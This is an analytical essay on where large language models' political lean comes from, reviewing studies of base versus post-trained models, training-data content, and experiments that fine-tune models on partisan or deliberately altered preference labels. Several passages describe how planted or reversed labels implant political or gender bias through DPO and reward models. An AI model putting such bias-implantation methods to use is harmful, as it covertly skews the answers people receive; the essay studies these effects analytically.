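For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, running each test ten times per model, between December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged -3.7 on the economic axis and -4.2 on the social one. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre, though the Nolan Test rated most of them as centrists. Rozado also gave the tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which scored close to the centre.

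Rozado called his base-model results inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions. This limits how strongly his comparison supports the critics. The base models look neutral and the assistants look left-wing, which is what we would expect if the training in between produced the lean.

### Why an incoherent model looks neutral

A base model continues text, so a quiz question may prompt it to write another question, a forum argument or nonsense. Rozado ended his prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:" to encourage the model to choose an answer. Even so, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. He retried each failed question up to ten times, which filled in many of the missing answers but did not make the answers more meaningful.

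He also used GPT-3.5 to match each response to one of the permitted answers, and checked a sample by hand. His labels matched GPT-3.5's 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% of the time for base models, so many of the answers recorded for base models may not be what their text meant.

Answers like these pull a score towards the centre. Political quizzes usually balance their items well enough that random answers average out near zero. Rozado included an imaginary respondent who answered at random, and most of the base models' scores were hard to tell apart from its scores. If a share $c$ of a model's answers reflects its lean $L$ and the rest are random, then

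$$\text{measured score} \approx c \times L$$

If a base model has a lean of -4 but gives meaningful answers only a quarter of the time, it scores about -1 on the quiz. If post-training then teaches it to answer meaningfully 95% of the time, it scores -3.8, a large move to the left even though its lean is still -4.

Rozado accepts that the lean could come from pretraining and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. His data fit that account as well as they fit the critics'. He also considers whether other companies' models acquired the lean from ChatGPT, since developers have used its answers as training examples, but he doubts that this could explain the lean in all 24 models.

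Open-ended text is a fairer test of base models than quizzes, because they are trained to continue text. In his 2025 follow-up, Rozado tested six base models with the same four measures he applied to chatbots. The base models again scored near the centre on the quizzes, but their vocabulary, policy recommendations and descriptions of public figures all leaned mildly left. Every base model still had a lower combined bias score than the least biased chatbot.

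The base models' mild lean is informative because random text should not favour one side on three measures, even if those measures share some weaknesses. The gap between base models and chatbots is harder to interpret because, as Rozado notes, incoherent text could also weaken the measures, in which case even "meticulously neutral" post-training would appear to add bias.

### One pair of models on twelve scales

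Comparing a group of base models with a group of chatbots also mixes different companies and model sizes. Comparing two versions of the same model avoids that problem. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam studied.

Neuman and colleagues began by asking the chatbots how much of their politics came from fine-tuning. The chatbots had scored 13% more liberal than their own estimates of a typical American. When asked to discount fine-tuning, they estimated that the gap would be 3%. This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot has no record of what each training stage did to it. The researchers say so, and note that the models speculated anyway. The answers probably repeat what people have written about RLHF.

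Comparing Llama before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence. The researchers tested both versions on 12 scales from political science and psychology. The fine-tuned assistant scored 11% more liberal on average than the earlier version, and the researchers conclude in their abstract that fine-tuning "generally increases liberal lean".

The average depends heavily on one scale, a set of statements about women, such as the claim that they seek power by controlling men. The base model strongly agreed every time and the assistant disagreed or strongly disagreed every time, a difference of 95%. Without that scale, the average shift is about 3%. Without the right-wing authoritarianism scale as well, the average shifts about 1% in the conservative direction. Scores moved left on seven of the 12 scales, moved right on four and stayed the same on one.

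The base model's answers are also hard to reconcile. It gave the liberal answer to all ten items on Pew's ideology scale, which offers a choice between two statements, but scored 68 out of 72 on the authoritarianism scale, which asks for agreement. A person with both scores would be very unusual, but a model's tendency to agree with statements could easily produce them. If so, the assistant would look more liberal partly because it no longer had that tendency.

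Many of the assistant's "liberal" shifts were moves to the middle. Its authoritarianism score fell from 68 to 40, the midpoint of the scale, and it chose "neither agree nor disagree" on a statement calling for a "mighty leader". It also landed on the midpoint for ideology, party identification and one scale about Black Americans. In the published scores, the base model was on average about 23% of a scale's range away from the midpoint, and the assistant was about 15% away. The same scores can therefore support the claim that post-training made Llama more liberal and the claim that it made Llama more moderate.

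### The political content of each stage's data

If training adds a political lean to a model, the training data might contain one. Few developers release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 3's, along with the model's base, SFT, DPO and final versions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined that data and the pretraining text of two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*

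They took random samples of the larger collections, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, the left outnumbered the right in every collection:

| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
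|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | last part of OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3 preference fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

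The labels are imperfect, but they may understate the imbalance toward the left. On news articles that people had already rated, the method identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count, which classified news articles by the known leanings of their outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

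Post-training data therefore contain less political content than web text, but that content is more one-sided. The example answers are the most one-sided. This matters for anyone who blames RLHF for a model's political slant, because the model learns to imitate those answers before preference fine-tuning starts.

The ratio of 4.46 for the DPO data shows which political side the material tends to be on, but not whether the preferred answers lean further left than the rejected ones. That comparison would reveal a political preference in the ratings. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so if both support renewable energy and the preferred one is merely clearer, the pair is left-leaning but teaches the model nothing about politics.

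### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' answers. They reused the 239 voting-advice statements from Ceron's earlier work, reworded them in the same ways, and collected 2,160 answers to each. They combined the answers into stances on eight issues, such as expanding the welfare state, restricting migration and protecting the environment. They scored each stance from -1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

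For the training data, they had a language model decide whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. If $S$ documents support it and $O$ oppose it, the data's stance is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, favouring more welfare spending, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposing free-market economic policy and restrictions on migration. Its leanings were weaker, and on two of the eight issues they were not statistically distinguishable from no stance. As with Rozado's base models, its leanings may have been weaker partly because it had trouble following the instructions.

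This is evidence against the idea that preference fine-tuning created OLMo 3's lean from nothing. It is more persuasive than the quiz results for base models because the lean was visible despite incoherence, which tends to hide one. A habit of agreeing is also an unlikely explanation, because the test included negated and opposite versions of every statement.

The models' stances closely matched those in their data:

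| OLMo 3 version | Data compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| After SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| After DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The correlations in the table can't show that SFT moved the model slightly to the left or that DPO moved it part of the way back. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and multiplying one set by any positive number leaves it unchanged. Suppose the data's stances on three issues are -0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. One model's stances are -0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and another's are -0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Both correlate perfectly with the data, though the second model's stances are three times as strong as the first's.

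With only eight issues, the confidence intervals are also so wide that the changes between stages could be chance. And each version is compared with different data. All six collections take the same side on every issue, so a model that had learned nothing political from SFT would probably still match the SFT data well.

The match also doesn't show what caused it. The data may have shaped the model, but another influence, such as the general politics of educated English writing, could make both look alike. Ceron and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. Measurement problems may also affect the correlation. Pythia's was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, which they attribute to its many invalid answers.

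Xu and colleagues found a similar but looser match using 32 US Supreme Court cases on which a survey had already asked Americans their views. In a case about Covid rules, for example, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court that states could not ban in-person religious gatherings. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, searched five large text collections for documents about each case, and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the ruling.

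Only two of the eight models, both early versions of OLMo, were pretrained on exactly the text the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with that text at 0.57 after SFT and 0.63 after further preference fine-tuning. These correlations account for about a third to two-fifths of the variation across cases, leaving most of it unexplained. The models' answers matched the opinions of the public, Democrats and Republicans much less closely.

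All eight models were already assistants, so the study cannot compare them with versions from before post-training. It does show that traces of the pretraining text can survive post-training. The researchers found no significant link with OLMo's post-training data, but the SFT data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10. They could easily have missed a real influence, especially if raters' choices on unrelated subjects affected the model's politics indirectly.

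### Partisan voices before, balanced text after

Tam used the same pair of Llama models as Neuman and colleagues but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Tam found that the base version's partisan voices gave way to balanced descriptions, and looked inside both versions for an explanation.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant version and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell the parties apart from the numbers at layer 18 of 32. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, the probe gives the Republican one a higher score about 93% of the time. It defines a direction $\hat{\omega}$ among the model's 4,096 numbers, and any text with internal representation $h$ then has a partisan score of

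$$s = h \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

Tam calculated scores for 84 sentence openings about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, with positive scores on the Republican side. The scores ran from -0.5 to 1.253 in the base model, a range of 1.753, and from -0.011 to 0.388 in the assistant, a range of about 0.4. One opening about the Heritage Foundation and another about the ACLU set the two ends of the base model's range, but the narrowing does not depend on them alone, since the standard deviation also fell by more than two-thirds, from 0.235 to 0.07.

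The assistant's scores averaged 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its text was balanced. Tam found that about two-thirds of this number was a constant that came from the collection of tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, numbered lists, which Republicans in the collection used more than Democrats did and which the assistant also uses often. So a partisan score can reflect style, and some of the narrowing after post-training may come from the assistant's uniform style rather than its politics.

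Tam then tried to steer both models toward partisan output by adding partisan features to their internal activations. When Tam added a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant kept describing what the programmes were designed to do. In earlier work, however, steering the assistant along the whole partisan direction had produced partisan text. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but mostly disconnects it from what the model writes, and calls the resulting neutrality a mask.

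The balanced text is the strongest part of this evidence because readers can see it themselves. The internal scores are less reliable because Tam trained the probe only on the assistant. The base model's scores therefore measure how widely its representations spread along the assistant's partisan direction, which may not reflect partisanship in the base model at all. A probe trained on the base model could give different results.

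The result also comes from one small model that Meta tuned without reinforcement learning. Other methods might have different effects even with the same ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) used different preference algorithms on the same preference data and found that they produced models with different values. Also, Grok's makers were not aiming for Llama's even tone.

### Two stage-by-stage studies of other biases

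Two studies from 2026 followed OLMo 3 through every stage of post-training. They show how differently two behaviors can develop in the same family of models, though neither study measured ideology.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. They asked the model each of 4,442 questions 30 times, then asked it again in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a bias if one answer made up more than 65% of the direct replies. They called the bias deep if the model usually gave the same answer in the scenarios, and shallow if it did not.

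| OLMo 3 7B version | Questions with a bias |
|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% |
| After SFT | 35.8% |
| After DPO | 46.2% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 51.5% |

Nearly all of the growth was in shallow biases, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. After SFT, for example, the model answered "42" to 73% of direct requests for a random number, but to only 13% of requests set in a scenario. Deep biases rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, and the deepest ones usually matched the base model's most common answer.

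If political answers behave the same way, a quiz with one fixed wording could show a lean that grows at every training stage, even if the views the model expresses consistently across wordings change little from the base model. This is a guess, since there is little reason to expect a preference for higher taxes to develop like a preference for monarch butterflies. But it is a good reason to distrust stage comparisons that use only one wording.

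Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a bias with a much sharper starting point. In the test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message breaks off just before the result, and Nguyen measures how likely the model is to continue with "heads" or "tails". A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability, but many assistants give a higher probability to the side that leads to the harmless task.

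In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, this preference was almost absent in the base model and after SFT, then appeared at the DPO stage. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a version for long reasoning, it did not appear at any stage, although that model also went through DPO. The chat model's preference data rank answers to users, while the reasoning model's data contrast a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's. Nguyen infers that the cause is preference data about how an assistant should behave, not DPO itself. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

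The largest jump came at SFT in one study and at DPO in the other. Neither result can replace a measurement of political lean, because RLHF or DPO could change one kind of preference without changing a model's politics.

### Added lean or added neutrality?

Claims that post-training adds a left-wing lean and claims that it adds neutrality can both be right. The studies used different instruments, models and stages:

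| Study | What it compared | How it measured politics | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Political Preferences of LLMs* | 5 base models and 24 chat models | 11 quizzes | from near the centre to the left |
| Rozado | 6 base models and 20 chat models | open text and quizzes | from mildly left to further left |
| Neuman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base and assistant | 12 survey scales | 11% more liberal, mostly because of one scale |
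| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B, base and assistant | sentence openings and internal scores | from many partisan voices to balanced text |
| Ceron and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B at four stages | voting-advice statements | same direction throughout, weaker in the base model |

Most of the conflict probably comes from the test instruments, which differ in whether the prompt demands a position. Tam tested the same two models as Neuman and colleagues, so a difference between models cannot be the reason. Imagine a base model that takes a side in 80% of its open-ended answers, sometimes left and sometimes right, with an average lean of -0.1 when it does. Its overall lean is $0.8 \times -0.1 = -0.08$. After post-training, it takes a side in only 10% of answers, but with an average lean of -0.6. Its overall lean is now $0.1 \times -0.6 = -0.06$, slightly closer to neutral. On a quiz that forces the model to take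 a side every time, however, its lean grows from -0.1 to -0.6.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the evidence fairly well. It would explain why some assistants write balanced text about abortion but still choose left-wing answers on questionnaires. It may also explain why Rozado found a lean in open text and Tam did not. Rozado asked for policy recommendations, and a model can't recommend a policy without favouring something. Tam used openings such as "Medicare for All would", which the assistant could complete by describing the subject without taking a side.

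Rozado tested chatbots including GPT-4o and Gemini, whose developers used their own data and rules. Results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI's preference data affected ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot repeat Tam's or Ceron's comparison on the most widely used chatbots because the developers do not release the base models or the intermediate versions.

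Critics of RLHF have the least support for their claim that preference fine-tuning is the stage responsible. Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, so they measure the combined effect of all post-training. A shift could come from the example answers, the preference data or learning to answer questions. Only the OLMo 3 study separates the stages for political stances. It found that the direction of the lean was already present before post-training, and that the most one-sided data was in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference fine-tuning may still have strengthened the lean. To find out how much, researchers would need to report the size of each stance at each stage, adjusted for the base model's incoherent answers, as well as how closely the pattern of stances matches the training data.

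## Experiments that change the preference data

The cleanest way to show that preference data cause a political lean is to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same prompts and answer pairs, but with the preferred answer in each pair swapped for one copy. If the copies end up with different politics, the labels caused the difference.

When DPO training begins, the assistant is identical to its starting model, so the ratio $q$ in the DPO formula is 1 for every answer. The loss on each pair is then $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, whichever answer raters preferred. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of the first update but doesn't change its size. Later updates may differ in size because a model can move more easily in one direction than the other.

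An experiment that changes the preference data can show that such data are able to give a chatbot a political lean. Whether a company's training did so also depends on what its raters preferred.

### Training on partisan pairs

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO to push two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to the right or the left. They collected posts from Truth Social, which has a largely conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger Llama model turned the posts into instructions and wrote two opposing answers to each. This produced 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

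The pairs are openly partisan. One instruction in the right-leaning set is a question about how the model checks its sources. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one relies on the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC.

The researchers trained the models on a single graphics processor, then asked them for their views on subjects such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They also gave the models the Political Compass Test. Both measures moved in the intended direction, as they had when Rozado trained GPT-3.5 on partisan material.

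The size of the change is harder to judge, because Agiza and colleagues reported it only in graphs and two of their five listed questions are identical. The left and right data sets also came from different websites, so they differed in subject matter as well as political leaning.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a mirrored experiment. It used 939 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans most often gave different answers. A language model rewrote each question as a chat message and wrote replies defending each option. In each party's training set, the preferred reply defended that party's most common answer and the rejected reply defended another option. The two sets covered the same questions and had 28,170 pairs each.

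The researchers trained four open assistants, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on each set. They tested them on about 265 new questions by checking whether the reply the model considered most probable matched the party's most common answer. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Version of the model | Match with Democrats when aimed at Democrats | Match with Republicans when aimed at Republicans |
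|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 40% | 35% |
| System prompt giving the user's party | 42% | 38% |
| SFT on the preferred replies | 46% | 39% |
| DPO on the pairs | 53% | 42% |

On questions that divided the parties, the models trained with DPO on Democrats' answers chose the Democratic answer 29 percentage points more often than the models trained on Republicans' answers. The models trained on Republicans' answers chose the Republican answer 25 points more often than the other group. Since the questions and the method were the same, this is strong evidence that preference data can change a model's political answers.

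With the same number of pairs, the match with Democrats rose by about 13 points but the match with Republicans rose by only 7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistants' existing left lean may have made them harder to move right, though they did not test this and trained each version only once. If they are right, hiring equal numbers of liberal and conservative raters would not guarantee a balanced chatbot.

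The training also affected advice on personal matters. The researchers gave the models Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The Democratic versions supported the posters more than the Republican versions did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. One poster had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital and later got into trouble over a lunch break. A Democratic version replied that he was not the bad guy for caring about her, while a Republican version stressed workplace policies.

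### Politicians' own answers

A model wrote the partisan answers in both of those experiments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) instead used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a voting-advice website. The comments covered about 200 questions over three elections.

Each training prompt named a party, a language and an issue. The preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same issue, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with ORPO, a method that combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty for failing to separate the two:

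$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)$$

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not giving it. The penalty falls as the preferred comment becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Before this training, chatbots represented different parties poorly. ChatGPT supported tuition vouchers for poorer pupils in almost identical words whether answering for the centre-left Social Democrats or the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The ORPO model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's. They were also closer to the candidates' real comments, scoring 0.64 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text, versus 0.38 for a model trained with SFT alone. Human judges preferred them in about 60% of comparisons.

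The preference pairs therefore taught the model something that imitation alone had not. But every prompt named a party, so the study measures how well the model can represent a party on request and provides little evidence about its views when no party is named. The choice of method may also matter, since Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO and RLHF and neither produced satisfactory answers, though they did not tune the settings.

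### From biased labels to a biased assistant

In ordinary RLHF, a bias in the labels has to pass to a reward model and then to the assistant. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) traces a bias through both steps, though the bias concerns gender rather than politics.

They gave three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) descriptions of people and asked which of two jobs suited each person better. Women made up at least 90% of the workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Every description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and the other details stayed the same.

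Each model first ranked the two possible recommendations according to Claude's constitution, which produced 400 preference pairs. Between 52% and 58% of the preferences matched gender stereotypes, depending on the model. The researchers then reversed each preference that did not match, with probability $q$. If a share $s$ matched at the start, the expected share afterwards is

$$s + (1-s)q$$

If $s$ is 0.55, for example, changing only the labels raises the share to 64% when $q$ is 0.2 and to 100% when $q$ is 1.

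Next, the researchers trained five existing reward models on the altered labels. Each reward model chose between two recommendations for each of 1,000 new people, who were again presented under two names. The researchers then used SFT to train the original language model to imitate each reward model's 2,000 choices, and asked the resulting assistants about roughly 200 more people.

The more labels Gaebler and colleagues reversed, the more often the assistants recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the altered data. Labels can therefore bias an assistant through a reward model, even on a subject the raters never judged. However, the method may exaggerate small preferences, because the higher-scoring answer always became the training example, even when its lead was narrow. The researchers ran each setting once and did not use reinforcement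 learning.

They also tested a reward made of 89 separately scored behaviours, most of them drawn from the constitution. With this reward, altering the labels had little effect on the assistants. One of the behaviours is treating comparable people differently because of who they are, but its score doesn't record which group benefits, so the reward couldn't directly favour stereotypes.

Political labels might not be blocked in the same way, because the reward scores liberal and conservative arguments separately. Biased labels could give one side's arguments more weight, though a developer could see and correct the unequal weights.

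In another experiment, the researchers changed those two weights by hand. They used the new rewards to select answers to 1,000 political questions and trained the three models on the selected answers. A GPT-5.6 model judged whether liberals or conservatives would like each new answer more. Changing the weights shifted the models' political lean across a range about as wide as the differences among existing chatbots, even on topics the researchers had left out of training, such as abortion and guns. So a reward can control political lean, and biased labels can alter a reward, but the researchers did not test whether altering political labels would change a model's lean.

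DPO can also pass on a bias that raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this with biases the researchers planted in the data and with real raters' preferences about length and formatting. DPO picked up the bias in every setting and model tested. For the planted bias, the starting model signed its answers with names from each group equally often, so any later imbalance must have come from the preference data. A modified version of DPO removed most of the bias.

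### Ratings from liberals and conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the critics' claim about raters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender, from a shared pool of 1,761 prompts and answers. Each participant rated five answers on qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness.

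Conservatives rated the answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o mini scored the new answers. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings (0.049, p = 0.010). Toxicity did not differ significantly between models trained on the two groups' ratings of emotional awareness.

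This is good evidence that raters' politics can affect a model even when the raters aren't asked to judge politics. But the effect was small, and Ali and colleagues did not measure the model's political lean. A more emotionally aware answer could support either side of a dispute about gender. The two groups may also have rated partly different answers, because each answer had only about three raters on average.

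How a developer combines ratings may matter as much as who provides them. In a separate test, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. That difference is larger than the one between liberal and conservative raters, although that comparison measured a quality other than toxicity.

### Ratings on neutral subjects

Researchers at Stanford tested whether raters can pass on their opinions without rating anything political. They used PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, and kept only conversations that participants had started without being asked to discuss values or controversies. They then used DPO to train four copies of a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, each on about 600 preference pairs from American, British, Chilean or Mexican raters.

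To look for political effects, they compared the models' answers with public opinion in the four countries, using an international set of 2,556 survey questions. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted each model's average similarity to the other three countries from its similarity to its own:

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
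| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Mexico | -0.016 |
| Chile | -0.033 |

All four confidence intervals included zero. The pattern of positive and negative scores isn't evidence of a transfer either. All four models were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, and four identical models with that tendency would produce the same pattern. The British-trained model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean-trained model did.

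The researchers found small differences in style. In 290 texts, the American-trained model used more colons and the British-trained one used more question marks. But a classifier using 22 style features identified the model correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This null result is weak evidence against transfer, because an effect could easily have been too small to detect. Zhao and colleagues used much larger models, nearly 50 times as many pairs per group, and explicitly political answers. The Stanford researchers also divided raters by country rather than party, and each country's raters had held different conversations.

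If larger experiments also found no effect, critics would have to give up the claim that progressive raters make a chatbot progressive regardless of what they rate. They could still argue that those raters favour progressive answers to political prompts, or that instructions about harm lead them to do so. Developers could then concentrate on the political part of their data and worry less about the politics of people who rate recipes or code.

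A positive result would need careful interpretation too. Kamal and colleagues found that training on maths can shift a model's quiz score, so a change after neutral training is not enough. The change would also have to follow the raters' opinions.

### How partisan labels differ from ordinary ratings

In the partisan datasets, one answer defends a political position and the other usually opposes it. Raters of ordinary preference data more often choose between two answers with similar politics.

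Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings come from an AI judge. At each stage they asked the models 550 questions about values and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT largely set the models' positions, and ordinary preference data changed them little because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that deliberately differed in values, preference training could change the models' positions, though the result depended on the algorithm.

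Their own figures suggest that "little" is too strong for some topics. They tested DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF) and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. The table gives the change in the average probability of each position after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points:

| Algorithm | Immigration: support | Neutral | Oppose | Climate change: support | Neutral | Oppose |
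|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | -10 | 0 | +20 | -18 | -1 |
| DPO | +2 | -12 | +10 | +1 | -10 | +10 |
| SimPO | +18 | -17 | -1 | +27 | -24 | -3 |

Neutral answers became less common every time. PPO and SimPO moved the models towards support, while DPO moved them mostly towards opposition. An ordinary dataset can therefore change political answers, but the ratings alone did not determine the direction, since it differed between training methods. Training may have rewarded more direct answers, which made existing leanings easier to see. The researchers did not train a comparison model on reversed ratings, so they could not separate the effect of the preferences from that of further training.

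A rough calculation also shows how diluted a political preference might be in ordinary data. In OLMo 3's preference data, about 2.3% of sampled documents had a political slant. Suppose a company has 100,000 pairs, that 2.3% of them offer a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and that raters choose the left-leaning one 55% of the time:

$$2{,}300 \times (0.55 - 0.45) = 230$$

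The left would have a surplus of only 230 choices among 100,000 pairs. *PoliTune*'s left-leaning set consisted of 2,300 pairs, all of which favoured the left. A small surplus can still matter if the penalty weight is low.

The partisan experiments therefore make the critics' explanation plausible, but they don't show that it is true of any commercial chatbot. The results could have been the same even if every major developer's preference data were perfectly balanced. The experiments also show that a developer, or anyone else with an open model and a modest budget, could give a model a political lean on purpose, though not that any company has done so.

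To show that a company's preference data created a political lean in its model, someone would have to retrain the model from the same starting point with the political preferences removed or reversed, and find that the lean shrank. Outsiders could try this with OLMo 3, but only the developers could do it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

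## Whether honesty and harmlessness imply a lean

The partisan training experiments treat a political lean as something developers can add or remove. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that they can't remove it without making their models worse. The argument has four steps:

1. Aligning a model means training it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
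2. A harmless model avoids hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and opposition to these is central to progressive ethics.
3. An honest model follows the best evidence, and the far right more often rejects that evidence, for example on climate change and vaccines.
4. An aligned model must therefore lean left, and researchers who call the lean a problem are arguing against alignment.

A conservative critic could accept much of this and conclude that alignment, as companies practise it, is partisan.

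The word "must" makes the claim so strong that one harmless and honest model without a left lean would refute it, though today's training might still tend to produce a lean. Hagendorff also attributes the lean to post-training, relying partly on Rozado's early comparison, whose base-model results Rozado called inconclusive. Helpfulness plays almost no part in the argument, and it can work against a left lean, since a conservative who asks for an essay against gun control wants a good one.

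### Who counts as a victim

Hagendorff connects harmlessness with the left by citing evidence that, for example, liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and left-of-centre governments tend to reduce inequality. But the list of traits is selective. In all four studies reported in *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, conservatives showed more empathy for liberals in distress than liberals showed for conservatives. Counting inequality as a harm also assumes a view of justice that many libertarians reject.

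Psychologists also disagree about how the two sides' moral concerns differ. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) surveyed 2,212 Americans for *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* and found that liberals cared more about compassion and fairness, while conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. People across the political spectrum exaggerated these differences. Hagendorff relies on this account and points out that developers' guidelines cover the liberal concerns but omit the conservative ones.

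Drawing on twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues argue instead in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that both sides care about harm but disagree about who is vulnerable to it. Liberals see minorities and the environment as much more vulnerable than chief executives or churches, while conservatives see all of these as equally vulnerable, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Concern can also depend on the victim's politics. In one study in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, conservatives expressed more concern about harm than liberals did when the potential victims were conservatives.

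If this explanation is right, "harmless" has little political content until someone decides who is vulnerable. Suppose a developer scores the harm in an answer $y$ as

$$H(y) = \sum_g v_g \, d_g(y)$$

where $d_g(y)$ is the damage to group $g$ and $v_g$ is how vulnerable the developer thinks that group is. One joke does 1 unit of damage to immigrants and another does 1 unit to churchgoers. The model refuses any request with a score above 0.5. If the developer gives immigrants a weight of 1 and churchgoers 0.3, the model refuses the first joke and writes the second. If both groups have a weight of 1 it refuses both jokes, and if both have 0.3 it writes both.

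Each version avoids harm as its developer understands it, but only the first treats the groups differently. A liberal can defend the unequal weights by arguing that an insult may do more damage to people who already face discrimination. But that is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, and it doesn't follow from the word "harmless".

### Would a conservative model be less aligned?

Hagendorff accepts that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but replies that current alignment work does not consider these values. That omission is a choice companies could change, so it can't make a left lean inevitable.

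A model trained on a conservative account of harm might warn that a policy would weaken families or churches. One trained on a libertarian account might treat force, fraud and state compulsion as harms, but not offence. Both could still give accurate medical advice and refuse to help with a bomb or a scam. The libertarian model would write insulting jokes more often, and whether that makes it less aligned depends on the disputed question of what counts as harm.

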